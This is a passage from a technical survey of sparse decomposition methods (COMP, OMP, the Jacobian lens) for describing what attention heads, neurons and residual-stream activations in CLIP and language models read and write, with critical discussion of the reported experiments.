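Most experiments that apply OMP to single units decompose what the unit writes. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) decomposes the effect of single neurons on the final image embedding. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) splits such effects further, by the attention head they pass through. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) works with the outputs of heads in language models. The main exception is SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which Gentile and colleagues use to describe what attention heads in CLIP's image encoder both read and write.

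| Study | Vector decomposed | Side | Dictionary | Atoms per vector | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentile and colleagues | Left singular vectors of a head's value-output matrix | Input | 1.35 million phrases | 5–50 | Reconstruction, coherence rating |
| Gentile and colleagues | Right singular vectors of the same matrix | Output | 1.35 million phrases | 5–50 | Reconstruction, image matching, model editing |
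| Gandelsman and colleagues | Main direction of a neuron's effect through later heads | Output | 10,000 or 30,000 words, or 28,000 image descriptions | 4–128 | Classification accuracy, adversarial images |
| Bu and Gandelsman | Direction of a neuron's effect through one head | Output | 30,000 words | Varied, including 64 | Classification accuracy |
| Basile and colleagues | A head's outputs on many prompts | Output | Vocabulary vectors, or a subset for one concept | 5 in lists, typically 50 for ranking | Inverting or amplifying heads |

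### How SITH splits a head

An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it takes information from. Its value-output matrix W determines what it takes from each token and what it adds to the residual stream. SITH analyzes only W. If a head attends to a single token with the vector x, it writes xW. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, splits this product into separate terms:

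xW = σ₁(x·u₁)v₁ + σ₂(x·u₂)v₂ + …

The left singular vectors uᵢ have unit length and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the right singular vectors vᵢ. Each uᵢ is a reading vector, and x·uᵢ is a pre-activation without a bias. The head then writes in the direction vᵢ, with a strength that also depends on the singular value σᵢ. In OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the main model in the study, each head has 64 pairs of uᵢ and vᵢ. Gentile and colleagues analyze the last four layers, which have 16 heads each, for a total of 4,096 pairs.

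To compare these directions with phrases, Gentile and colleagues pass each direction through the encoder's last normalisation and projection, which map it into the space shared by CLIP's image and text embeddings. As in SpLiCE, they then subtract the average image embedding from the directions and the average phrase embedding from the phrases. They call the method data-free because it finds and describes directions without running the model on a probing dataset, although they computed the average image embedding over CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned images.

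### COMP's selection rule

SITH describes each direction with COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), which is non-negative OMP with a bonus for atoms that resemble those already chosen. At each step it selects the unused atom dⱼ with the largest value of

dⱼ·r + λ · (average of dⱼ·dᵢ over the atoms dᵢ chosen so far),

where r is the remainder. The first step has no bonus. The refit works as in non-negative OMP, and with λ = 0 the two algorithms are the same. For their example lists and model edits, Gentile and colleagues use λ = 0.3 and five atoms.

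The remainder shrinks as COMP adds atoms, but the bonus does not, so the bonus has more influence on later selections. It can make COMP select an atom that doesn't reduce the error. Suppose a direction is 0.98 "cat" plus 0.2 "car", where the two atoms are perpendicular, and the dictionary also contains "kitten", which has a cosine of 0.8 with "cat" and 0 with "car". COMP selects "cat" first, which leaves 0.2 "car". In the second step, "car" scores 0.2 and "kitten" scores 0 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.24, so COMP selects "kitten", and the refit gives it a coefficient of zero. Ordinary non-negative OMP would have selected "car" in that step, leaving no error.

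When the direction contains equal amounts of "cat" and "car", COMP finds both, because "car" scores 0.71 in the second step. With this dictionary, COMP picks "kitten" instead of "car" only when "car" has a coefficient below 0.24 and so makes up less than about 6% of the direction's squared length.

### Fidelity and coherence

Gentile and colleagues score the descriptions for fidelity and coherence. To measure fidelity, they map the weighted sum of a singular vector's concepts back into the residual stream and compute its cosine with the vector. To measure coherence, they have the language model GPT-5-mini rate each list of concepts from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (one clear theme). The model receives the phrases and their coefficients, but not the vector or any images.

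Gentile and colleagues compared three methods with 5, 10, 20 and 50 concepts per vector. Taking the concepts closest to the vector gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions, which hardly improved with more concepts because the extra ones covered the same part of the vector. Non-negative OMP reconstructed the vectors well but mixed unrelated concepts even with five. COMP gave the best balance between coherence and reconstruction. None of the methods reconstructed every vector closely, even with 50 concepts. The researchers suspect that some directions also carry information that has no verbal description.

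The methods ranked in the same order in all four layers, but both scores were lower in earlier layers. One likely reason is that earlier layers represent simpler visual features, for which the dictionary has few phrases. Another is that the model applies the projection into the shared space only to the stream after the last layer, so using it on directions from earlier layers introduces an error.

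The dictionary also affects fidelity. Gentile and colleagues compared four:

- 3,498 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for TextSpan, an earlier method that labels whole heads
- SpLiCE's 15,000 common words and phrases
- 153,000 entries from WordNet, a lexical database of English
- 1.35 million entries from ConceptNet

ConceptNet gave the highest fidelity for every method and number of concepts tested. Gentile and colleagues point out that SpLiCE drops near-duplicates, such as "cherry red" when "scarlet red" is included, and that both SpLiCE and TextSpan leave out sexual and violent terms, even though CLIP represents them.

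Part of ConceptNet's advantage comes from its size. In CLIP's 768-dimensional shared space, a random direction's best match typically has a cosine of about 0.13 among 3,498 random atoms and about 0.18 among 1.35 million. A larger dictionary therefore fits even meaningless vectors better, so random directions would be a useful baseline for fidelity scores.

### Results for the writing side

Many descriptions of the writing side have an obvious theme. For the strongest direction of one head in the last layer, COMP returned "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". Others require some background knowledge to understand, such as the top concept for a green and purple direction in a larger CLIP model, "lakers and celtics", which are two basketball teams with these colors. Some phrases seem to match a word more than its meaning, such as "orange revolution"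 for a direction about the color orange.

Gentile and colleagues tested whether the descriptions preserve what matters for classification by replacing the singular vectors in the last layer with their reconstructions. Accuracy on four image datasets hardly changed. However, classification depends only on differences between a limited set of classes, so errors in other directions can leave accuracy unchanged.

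They also retrieved the CC12M images whose internal vectors were most similar to each singular vector, and had a vision-language model rate how well the images matched the concepts. SITH's descriptions scored higher than TextSpan's, which apply to whole heads. But they instructed the rating model to use imagination and accept symbolic and metaphorical connections, so a high score is only weak evidence that the exact phrases are accurate.

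Model editing provides stronger evidence. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds that do not match their habitats, and CLIP often relies on the background. GPT-5-mini read the five-concept descriptions of all 4,096 directions and rated how strongly each referred to an outdoor location. Gentile and colleagues then set σᵢ to zero for every direction rated 3 or higher out of 5. Overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%, and accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered both figures slightly, to 72.0% and 45.1%. Removing whole heads based on TextSpan's labels gave 81.8% and 68.0%, so coarser descriptions were enough for most of the improvement.

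Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening directions related to a classification task and weakening the rest raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets. In a retrieval test with unsafe queries, suppressing unsafe concepts raised the success rate from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. A CLIP model trained for safety reached 46.3% for text queries and 62.3% for image queries.

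Fine-tuning changes the weights for a known purpose, so it offers a test with a partly known answer. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets or birds and applied SITH to the difference between the new and old matrices. The descriptions included "alpine flowers", "english bulldog" and "black catbird", and GPT-5-mini judged most of them relevant to the training data. However, one related concept out of five was enough for a "yes", and for the flower dataset anything to do with nature counted as related. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the rate of "yes" answers for directions from the original weights.

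### Results for the reading side

The directions a head reads are more relevant to explaining a unit's input than the directions it writes, but there is less evidence about them. Gentile and colleagues compared fidelity and coherence again using the left singular vectors of the last layer. The three methods ranked as before, and fidelity was slightly lower than for the writing directions. They again attribute the gap to the projection, because a head reads the stream as earlier layers left it, which is further from the final output than what the head writes.

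They also list concepts for the five strongest pairs in several heads. The two sides of a pair usually name different members of the same category. In one color head, a direction that reads "orange" writes "purple", and one that reads "yellow" writes "blue". In a head for places, the strongest pair reads rooms in a house and writes outdoor locations. A head for numbers in another CLIP variant reads 4 and writes 8.

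Reversing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign of each pair is arbitrary. Since COMP allows only positive coefficients, it describes only one end of each axis. If a reading direction points toward orange and away from blue, COMP names it "orange", but with the opposite sign it would name it "blue" and describe the other end of the writing direction too. A more complete description would decompose each vector and its negative, because the description of −vᵢ is the relevant one when x·uᵢ is negative.

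The editing experiments can't confirm the reading descriptions. Setting σᵢ to zero removes a reading direction together with its writing direction, and the researchers used only the writing descriptions to choose which pairs to remove.

This approach also assumes that singular vectors are meaningful directions. But singular vectors have to be perpendicular to each other, and features in superposition are not. If two singular values are equal, rotating the corresponding pairs of singular vectors gives an equally valid decomposition, so the individual directions are arbitrary. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examined when singular vectors match features, but for the query-key matrix, which determines where a head attends.

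They trained a toy network to store features and attend to tokens with particular pairs of features. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one relevant pair, the matrix developed a single large singular value whose two singular vectors matched the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 relevant pairs, all 40 relevant features matched singular vectors, because training had made them nearly perpendicular. Nobody can observe the true features of GPT-2 and Pythia directly, but Franco and colleagues found that a few singular directions account for much of a head's attention score in these models, which is indirect evidence of the same alignment.

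They also prove what happens with one relevant pair if features overlap. Let the columns of X be all the features that can occur in the query token, and x₁ the one that should attract attention. The left singular vector is then proportional to

(XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁.

This has the same direction as x₁ if the features spread evenly over all directions, or if x₁ is perpendicular to all the other features, but in general it does not. For example, if the only features are "red" (1, 0) and "tomato" (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, and "red" is the relevant one, the formula gives (1, −0.75), or (0.8, −0.6) at unit length. This direction has a cosine of 0.8 with "red" and is perpendicular to "tomato", so the "tomato" feature doesn't affect the head's attention.

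OMP decomposes the direction as 1.25 "red" minus 0.75 "tomato". With non-negative coefficients, the best description is 0.8 "red", which leaves 36% of the squared length unexplained. This description names the right feature but omits the part of the direction that cancels interference. If value-output matrices behave similarly, some of what COMP fails to reconstruct on the reading side may also cancel interference.

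### Does rewarding coherence make a description truer?

COMP's coherence scores don't measure how well its phrases describe the vector. The rater doesn't see the vector, and COMP selects phrases partly for their similarity to one another, so its lists would get higher scores even if the vector were random. Non-negative OMP does better on fidelity, the only measure that involves the vector.

For a polysemantic unit, the bonus can make the description worse. The list for a neuron that responds to cats and a little to cars should include both, but in the example above COMP replaced "car" with "kitten". The coefficients in the published lists are mostly between 0.1 and 0.25, and a bonus of 0.3 times the average cosine is about as large, so it probably determines many of the selections. Near-synonyms can therefore displace weak secondary meanings, though strong ones should remain in the list.

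The bonus is also reasonable if singular vectors usually have one theme plus some noise. With 1.35 million phrases to choose from, some will fit a remainder by accident, as "salty flavor" did with a negative coefficient for CLIP's embedding of a tiger, and preferring related phrases helps to avoid such matches. The description then fits the vector less closely but could describe the theme more accurately. The coherent lists can't establish that the vectors have a single theme, because COMP was designed to produce coherent lists.

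To decide between these views, the same image and editing tests would have to be run with descriptions from non-negative OMP. Gentile and colleagues report these tests only for SITH with COMP. Even a better editing result with COMP would be ambiguous, because GPT-5-mini chooses the directions from their descriptions, and coherent lists may be easier for it to classify. A cleaner test would take concepts that appear with λ = 0 and disappear with λ = 0.3, and check whether images of them change the direction's response. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that the bonus makes descriptions easier to read. Running COMP with both settings takes little computation, and the concepts that drop out are good candidates for a second meaning.

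### CLIP neurons through later attention heads

Naming what a CLIP neuron writes is harder than it is for a head. The direct effect of these neurons on the final image embedding is nearly constant across images. Switching a neuron off is also uninformative, since others tend to compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measure the neuron's second-order effect, which is the part of its output that passes through later attention heads and from there goes directly to the final embedding. For an image, this effect is the sum of

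p · a · (P W z)

over all later heads and all tokens. Here p is the neuron's activation at a token, a is the attention that the head gives this token when it updates the token whose vector becomes the image embedding, z is the vector the neuron writes, W is the head's value-output matrix (acting here on a column vector), and P is the final projection. Only p and a depend on the image.

They used a CLIP model with 12 layers and measured each layer's importance by replacing the effects of all its neurons with their averages over about 5,000 images. ImageNet classification accuracy fell most when they did this to layers 8 to 10. They then kept each neuron's effect only on the images where it was largest and used the average for the rest, which hardly changed accuracy. They concluded from this that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

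A neuron's effect could point in a different direction for every image, because different heads can carry it. Gandelsman and colleagues found that one direction per neuron was enough for classifying ImageNet. They took the first principal component of each neuron's largest effects and replaced every effect in a layer with a multiple of this direction plus the average. Accuracy dropped only negligibly, even though in layer 9 the first component explains only 48% of the variance in the effects.

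OMP then decomposes this direction into text embeddings. The dictionaries were the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. With 128 atoms per neuron, the reconstructed directions gave nearly the original accuracy. Full descriptions did better than single words when there were few atoms, but the difference disappeared with more. These results also need a baseline, because the model's shared space has only 512 dimensions. In that space, 128 random directions would capture a quarter of a typical vector's squared length, and OMP chooses its atoms to capture more.

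The words with the largest coefficients often match the images on which the neuron has its largest effect. One neuron's words include "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", and another's include "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". The second neuron's top images show both cars and boats, so it does seem to be polysemantic. These images also link the output description to the neuron's input, because the effect grows with the neuron's activation. But the effect also depends on attention, so the words describe what the neuron writes and are only indirect evidence of what it reads.

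The published lists show four of the 128 atoms and change with the dictionary. For the "yacht" neuron, the image descriptions mention a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff, but no boat. For another neuron, "runners" and "races" have positive coefficients in the word list, but "Photograph taken during a race" has a negative one in the description list. This is probably because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a coefficient's sign is meaningful only relative to the other signs in the same list, unless one checks the direction against actual images.

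### Adversarial images from word lists

If the words describe the neurons correctly, they should be usable for predicting a classifier's mistakes. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this with classifiers that distinguish two classes, such as dog and deer. They selected the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions were most relevant to the distinction. They scored each word by multiplying its coefficient in each neuron's decomposition by that neuron's relevance, then summing over the 100 neurons.

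The researchers gave the 25 highest-scoring words to a language model, which wrote image descriptions that combined them with the correct class and avoided the wrong class. A text-to-image model then produced 100 images per trial, and the researchers removed those that did not show the right objects. For example, if a neuron writes toward both "elephant" and "dog", adding elephants to a picture of a cat may push CLIP toward "dog".

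For dog and deer, the method fooled CLIP with an average of 22.7 images out of 100. Choosing words similar to the difference between the two class embeddings, without using neurons, fooled it 3.3 times, and using words from random neurons fooled it 0.3 times. For the other four pairs of classes, the method succeeded 5.3 to 8 times. It had the highest average for all five pairs, though for bird and frog its lead over similar words (8.0 against 5.0) was small compared with the variation between trials.

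This is a better test than reconstruction because it checks predictions about new images. It also shows that the words contain information beyond their similarity to the classes. But most images did not fool CLIP, and the scores combine 100 neurons, so the result supports the decompositions as a group more than any particular word in them. Gandelsman and colleagues also left out how neurons influence later queries and keys, and how neurons interact, either of which could cancel a predicted effect.

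### Pairs of a neuron and a head

Bu and Gandelsman applied the same approach to CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older type of image network. These models end with one attention layer, so each neuron in the last convolutional block affects the embedding through that layer's heads. Bu and Gandelsman decomposed the effect of each neuron-head pair.

They found that a single direction describes each neuron-head pair. Replacing the effects with multiples of these directions left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, while one direction per neuron gave 66.9% and four gave 70.0%. One direction is enough for a pair because the neuron contributes one number per token, which the head multiplies by an attention weight and a fixed row of its value-output matrix. Every image therefore gives a multiple of the same row, and one could decompose that row directly without collecting any effects. A whole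 neuron needs more directions because it combines the rows of 48 heads in proportions that vary between images.

The effects are also concentrated in a small share of the pairs. Keeping 20% of them and replacing the rest with averages reduced accuracy by only about 5%. With 64 words per pair from the list of 30,000, accuracy was higher than the neuron baseline, but this comparison favors the pairs because 48 pairs per neuron allow up to 48 times as many coefficients.

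OMP can miss the most specific part of a meaning. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies, and its top words are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". The top images for one of its pairs show clothing with butterflies on it. OMP gives this pair "butterfly" (2.64), "roses" (−1.17) and "grizzlies" (0.91), and Bu and Gandelsman found nothing like "clothing" in its decomposition. Adding "butterfly clothing" to the dictionary would probably not help, because the pair's direction is much closer to "butterfly". Bu and Gandelsman had to find such sub-concepts by comparing images, with help from ChatGPT.

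For another pair whose top images show people, the leading words are "cnn", "cto" and "varsity", the last two with negative coefficients. Many more pairs than neurons have top images that closely resemble each other, but pairs are still often polysemantic. A pair therefore gives a cleaner direction than a neuron, but its name may still be wrong.

### Attention heads in language models

For language models, Basile and colleagues use the rows of the unembedding matrix as their dictionary. These are the vocabulary vectors that score the next word. They collect what a head writes on many prompts, average it over the tokens of each prompt, and apply simultaneous OMP so that all prompts share one set of atoms. The method does not use the weights with which the head reads.

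Their method extends the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. They point out that the logit lens is equivalent to one step of matching pursuit on a single example. Later steps remove what earlier tokens explain, so the lists are more varied. For one head of Mistral-7B, simultaneous OMP on trivia questions returns "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton". The most frequent logit-lens tokens for the same head are "vaccine", "Covid", "pandemic", "COVID" and "Soviet". For other heads, the lists contain nationalities, months or numbers.

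To find heads for a chosen concept, Basile and colleagues restrict the dictionary to words for that concept and rank heads by the share of variance these words explain. They test the ranking by multiplying the output of the top heads by −1. As controls, they do the same to ten random sets of other heads from the same layers and to heads selected with the logit lens.

In Mistral-7B, inverting eight attention heads chosen for country names, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions declined more gradually. Inverting random heads had no significant effect, and inverting heads chosen with the logit lens reduced performance equally on both kinds of questions.

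*Head Pursuit* reports similar results for other concepts. Inverting the 32 heads it selected as related to toxic words reduced the number of toxic outputs to 66% of the original on one set of prompts and 49% on another. When the heads were selected with the logit lens instead, the figures were 71% and 68%, and with random heads they were 113% and 95%. With only eight heads, the two selection methods worked about equally well on the second set.

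The most specific effects appeared in image captions by LLaVA, a language model that also takes images as input. Inverting eight heads selected for colors reduced the number of color words to 27% of the original, while a standard score of caption quality stayed at 96% of its original value. Inverting eight heads selected with the logit lens left the number of color words unchanged. Multiplying the first eight heads by 5 instead of inverting them raised the number of color words by 53%, and multiplying 32 heads raised it to 2.4 times the original. Amplification also increased the number of words about sentiment and quantity.

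In image classification, the advantage over simpler choices was less consistent. Inverting 32 selected heads in LLaVA reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to 12% of its original value, but inverting 32 heads chosen with the logit lens reduced it to 14%. On textures, inverting eight selected heads had no effect. In Gemma 3 12B, inverting 32 random heads lowered accuracy on traffic signs to 41%, so the drop to zero with the selected heads is harder to attribute to a specific concept.

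These interventions are good evidence that the selected heads matter for a concept. They do not directly test the lists of five tokens, because the ranking uses a separate dictionary that the researchers chose for the concept. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy word lists can also result in selecting the wrong heads. Inverting a head reverses everything it writes, including directions that none of the chosen words describe.

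## Decomposing the residual stream into words

Basile and colleagues used vocabulary vectors to describe what single attention heads write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) uses a related dictionary to describe the whole residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a given layer and token. The next layer's units receive this vector after normalisation, and its neurons receive it after that layer's attention heads have also added their output. The method therefore decomposes the input activation x rather than a reading vector.

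### One direction for every token

The logit lens uses the same vocabulary vectors at every layer, and its results get worse at layers farther from the output. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) gives each token a separate vector at each layer, based on how a change at that layer affects the model's later outputs.

A small change to the residual stream at one layer and one token position passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. For small changes the effect is linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final vector per unit change in coordinate j of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over all starting positions, all later positions and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, which gives one square matrix J per layer.

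If u is the vocabulary vector of a token, the token's score for an activation x is, apart from normalisation,

u·(Jx) = (Jᵀu)·x.

The vector Jᵀu is the token's J-lens vector. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging over prompts matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the words a direction generally promotes with effects specific to that prompt.

The J-lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The top words are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and they are predictions of the next token in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore focus on the layers between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, which they call the workspace.

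When used as atoms, J-lens vectors have the same weakness as linear probe weights. Each is an average gradient, the direction in which a change to x raises a token's score fastest. It is therefore a kind of reading vector and may differ from the direction along which the model writes the concept.

### From a ranking to a sparse sum

The simplest way to use the J-lens is to rank all tokens by their scores, but the top tokens tend to be forms of the same word. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, built Jacobian lenses for models that take images as well as text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B the Canadian flag and asked which country it represents. Six of the eight highest-ranking tokens just before the answer were forms of "Canada" or "Canadian", including the Chinese name for Canada.

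To get a less redundant list, Gurnee and colleagues approximate x with a non-negative combination of k J-lens vectors, where k is usually at most 25. They find the combination with gradient pursuit, the variant of OMP that replaces the exact refit with a gradient step. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space, and the combination found for x the J-space component of x.

Huang and Wang use non-negative OMP for the same purpose. They first subtract the average activation for other concepts under the same question. Only tokens that contain a letter are eligible. (When they intervene on the model, they use a different coefficient update that takes less computation.)

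For the Canadian flag, the 25 selected tokens include "maple", which ranks only 116th by score but has one of the five largest coefficients. After the pursuit subtracts "Canada", other spellings of the name explain little of what remains of the vector, but "maple" still explains part of it. The choice is plausible because the flag shows a maple leaf, though a large coefficient alone would not establish this. For a bicycle, the first 15 tokens include "bicycle", "bike" and "road". Raising the limit to 25 adds "riders" and "handle", and raising it to 35 adds "gravel" and "fork".

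Huang and Wang compared these sets with lists of word forms for the same concepts, on 46 flags and 100 photographs. The pursuit's sets reconstructed the activations much better, but the fullest lists of word forms contained more of the ten highest-ranking tokens. The words that an activation promotes, as shown by a ranking, can therefore differ from the words that a sparse decomposition combines to reconstruct it.

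Centring was essential for images. Without it, tokens such as "photo" and "image" ranked near the top for the average patch activation of almost every picture. After Huang and Wang subtracted the mean over a set of ordinary photographs, the name of the object ranked higher and the uninformative tokens tended to drop out.

### How many words an activation holds

To find out how many J-lens vectors improve the fit by more than chance, Gurnee and colleagues compare them with an equally large set of random directions. At each token and layer, they add J-lens vectors one at a time and record how much each one improves the reconstruction. They define occupancy as the number of vectors at which this improvement falls below that of the random set. Occupancy is near zero in the first third of the layers, then rises to a plateau with a median of about 25, though it varies between contexts.

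They then set the number of atoms to the median occupancy and measured the variance explained at five workspace layers. The J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% beyond what the random directions explained.

The baseline also explains part of the activation. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 100,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.07 with a given vector, and the best 25 together explain about 8% of its squared length. In a stream with 16,384 dimensions, they would explain about 2%. The total share explained is therefore somewhat larger than the reported excess, but most of the activation remains unexplained by either measure.

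Random directions are also a weak control. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and J-lens vectors might align with the high-variance directions for reasons unrelated to individual words. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations would test for this. Gurnee and colleagues use a covariance-matched control in a separate measurement on SAE features.

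Several vectors can represent one concept together, so an occupancy of 25 does not necessarily mean 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and counted how many of them ranked in the top 25 at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the list switched from animals to colors, a single color displaced most of the animals. The 25 vectors may therefore represent one category as a list of its members.

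### Swapping the sparse part

Because the J-space component holds so little of the variance, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the rest of the network uses it. In the basic experiment, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the amounts of two J-lens vectors in the stream, for example "soccer" and "rugby", and left everything perpendicular to both unchanged. The model then named rugby instead of soccer.

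This result follows partly from how J-lens vectors are constructed, since they come from effects on output tokens. For a fairer comparison, the researchers constructed concept vectors without the lens, by recording the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. Gradient pursuit with k = 16 then split each vector into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

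They repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same length. A swap counted as a success if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |

The 6–7% of variance explained is not corrected for chance. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 random directions, the best 16 would explain 5 or 6% of any vector, though less in a wider stream. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the chosen words fit, and the swaps are much better evidence. But scaling both parts to the same length favors the J-space component, because the remainder is almost four times as long in the original concept vector. The experiment therefore compares the two parts' effects per unit of length, not their effects in an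 ordinary forward pass.

A second experiment is further from the definition of the lens, because the model never says the swapped concept. On the question about the web-spinning animal, for example, swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. To test whether the "spider" vector simply contains some of the vector for "8", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

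They again built vectors for the intermediate concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. With k = 25, the J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping this component changed the model's top answer to the intended one on 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder of each vector succeeded on 28% of trials.

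So the remainder carries some usable information about the intermediate concept. This figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the original concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values throughout the network. They conclude that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. However, holding those coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept active, which could itself preserve the old answer.

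A word can also be present in the stream without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the language's name in the stream with another, such as "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish when asked to. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in both tasks. A decomposition of x therefore cannot show which task the model uses a word for.

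Huang and Wang obtained similar results with images. They replace the part of an activation that lies in the span of the directions selected for two concepts with the corresponding part from a run on another image. For instance, when a model is asked for the capital of the country whose flag is shown, replacing Canada with Australia in this way can change the answer from "Ottawa" to "Canberra". The effects generally grew with the number of directions. This fits their view that one token captures only part of a concept, but we would expect some growth anyway because larger sets replace more of the activation.

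### What individual neurons read

The swaps measure effects on the whole model, but Gurnee and colleagues also compared J-lens vectors with the weights of individual neurons. For each neuron, they found the vector with the highest cosine to its weights in a pool of J-lens vectors and weight vectors of neurons in adjacent layers. The pool contained equal numbers of each, so the best match would be a J-lens vector 50% of the time by chance. It was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons before the workspace layers and 60–65% within them.

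In a second test, the researchers sorted SAE features by how sharply their J-lens scores peaked on a few tokens, and took 2,000 from each of six ranges. For up to 42% of neurons, the feature direction closest to the reading vector came from the group with the sharpest peaks, and for 6% it came from the group with the flattest. Chance would give about 17% for each group. The preference for sharply peaked features was strongest in the early workspace layers for neurons' reading weights, and in the later ones for their writing weights.

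As a group, the next layer's neurons also amplify J-lens vectors more strongly than the other directions tested. When the researchers fed single directions into that layer, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did. The output directions of individual neurons produced outputs about as long as random directions did. However, a single direction is an unusual input, and its effect in a real activation depends on what else is present.

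These statistics cover many neurons, so they do not show what any particular neuron responds to. Explaining one neuron's response would still require computing the contributions of the words and the remainder to it.

The J-lens can describe a unit's reading vector without a sparse fit, by ranking tokens according to their inner products with the vector. This is the product listing from an earlier section with a better dictionary for middle layers. For one transcoder feature, the reading side gives the word for water in several languages and common French words such as "avec" and "école". The writing side gives "eau" and fragments that begin with "ea". The feature apparently detects the concept of water in a French context and starts to write the French word.

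Another feature fires when the sum of two numbers ends in 95. Its reading vector scores highly for numbers that end in 5 and for numbers whose last two digits are close to 95. Only sums ending in 95 fully meet both conditions, and the feature's writing side promotes exactly those sums.

### Why the words explain so little

Gurnee and colleagues take the small share of variance to mean that most of the stream's content lies outside the J-space. Their analysis of SAE features supports this, since at most about 15% of the features point mainly along a few J-lens vectors, not counting those that just promote the next token. The others include one for the loop variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. A model needs such information to process text but rarely has to put it into words.

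The dictionary is probably also imprecise. If a J-lens vector only roughly matches the direction the model uses for a concept, it leaves much of that concept unexplained. In the early workspace layers, the next layer amplified the SAE features most aligned with the J-space even more than it amplified the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suspect these features are closer to the directions the model uses. Some of the unexplained variance may therefore come from concepts that do have names.

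The share of variance a direction explains is a poor measure of its effect on later layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a direction favored by the lens can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance. For example, suppose activations have two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and later layers ignore the first and amplify the second. The lens picks out the second, which accounts for about 1% of the variance. If the standard deviations were swapped, the lens would pick out the same coordinate, which would then account for about 99%.

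Removing J-lens content has selective effects, which is another reason not to judge it by its size. At each token across a wide band of layers, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's projection onto the ten strongest J-lens vectors, excluding those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy fell to near zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. The model also did better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

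However, a short list of words doesn't fully explain a computation, even when the words are right. The researchers traced how Claude Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) · 2 + 7, using J-lens vectors from the decomposition as nodes and a separate node for each remainder. The intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 appeared in that order, along with a node for "doubled". Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is correct for 21 · 3 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely, and replacing 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely.

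But most of the influence on the output passed through the remainders. Swapping the 4 and the 17 for other numbers in the J-space had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside that space. The pursuit also selected wrong but related words, such as 26 and 29 where the model was computing 21. Gurnee and colleagues explain that its greedy selection can pick a related word while a concept is still forming, and the right one only a few layers later.

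For a single unit, so small a share removes even the weak guarantee that a short remainder provides.

### What averaging keeps and loses

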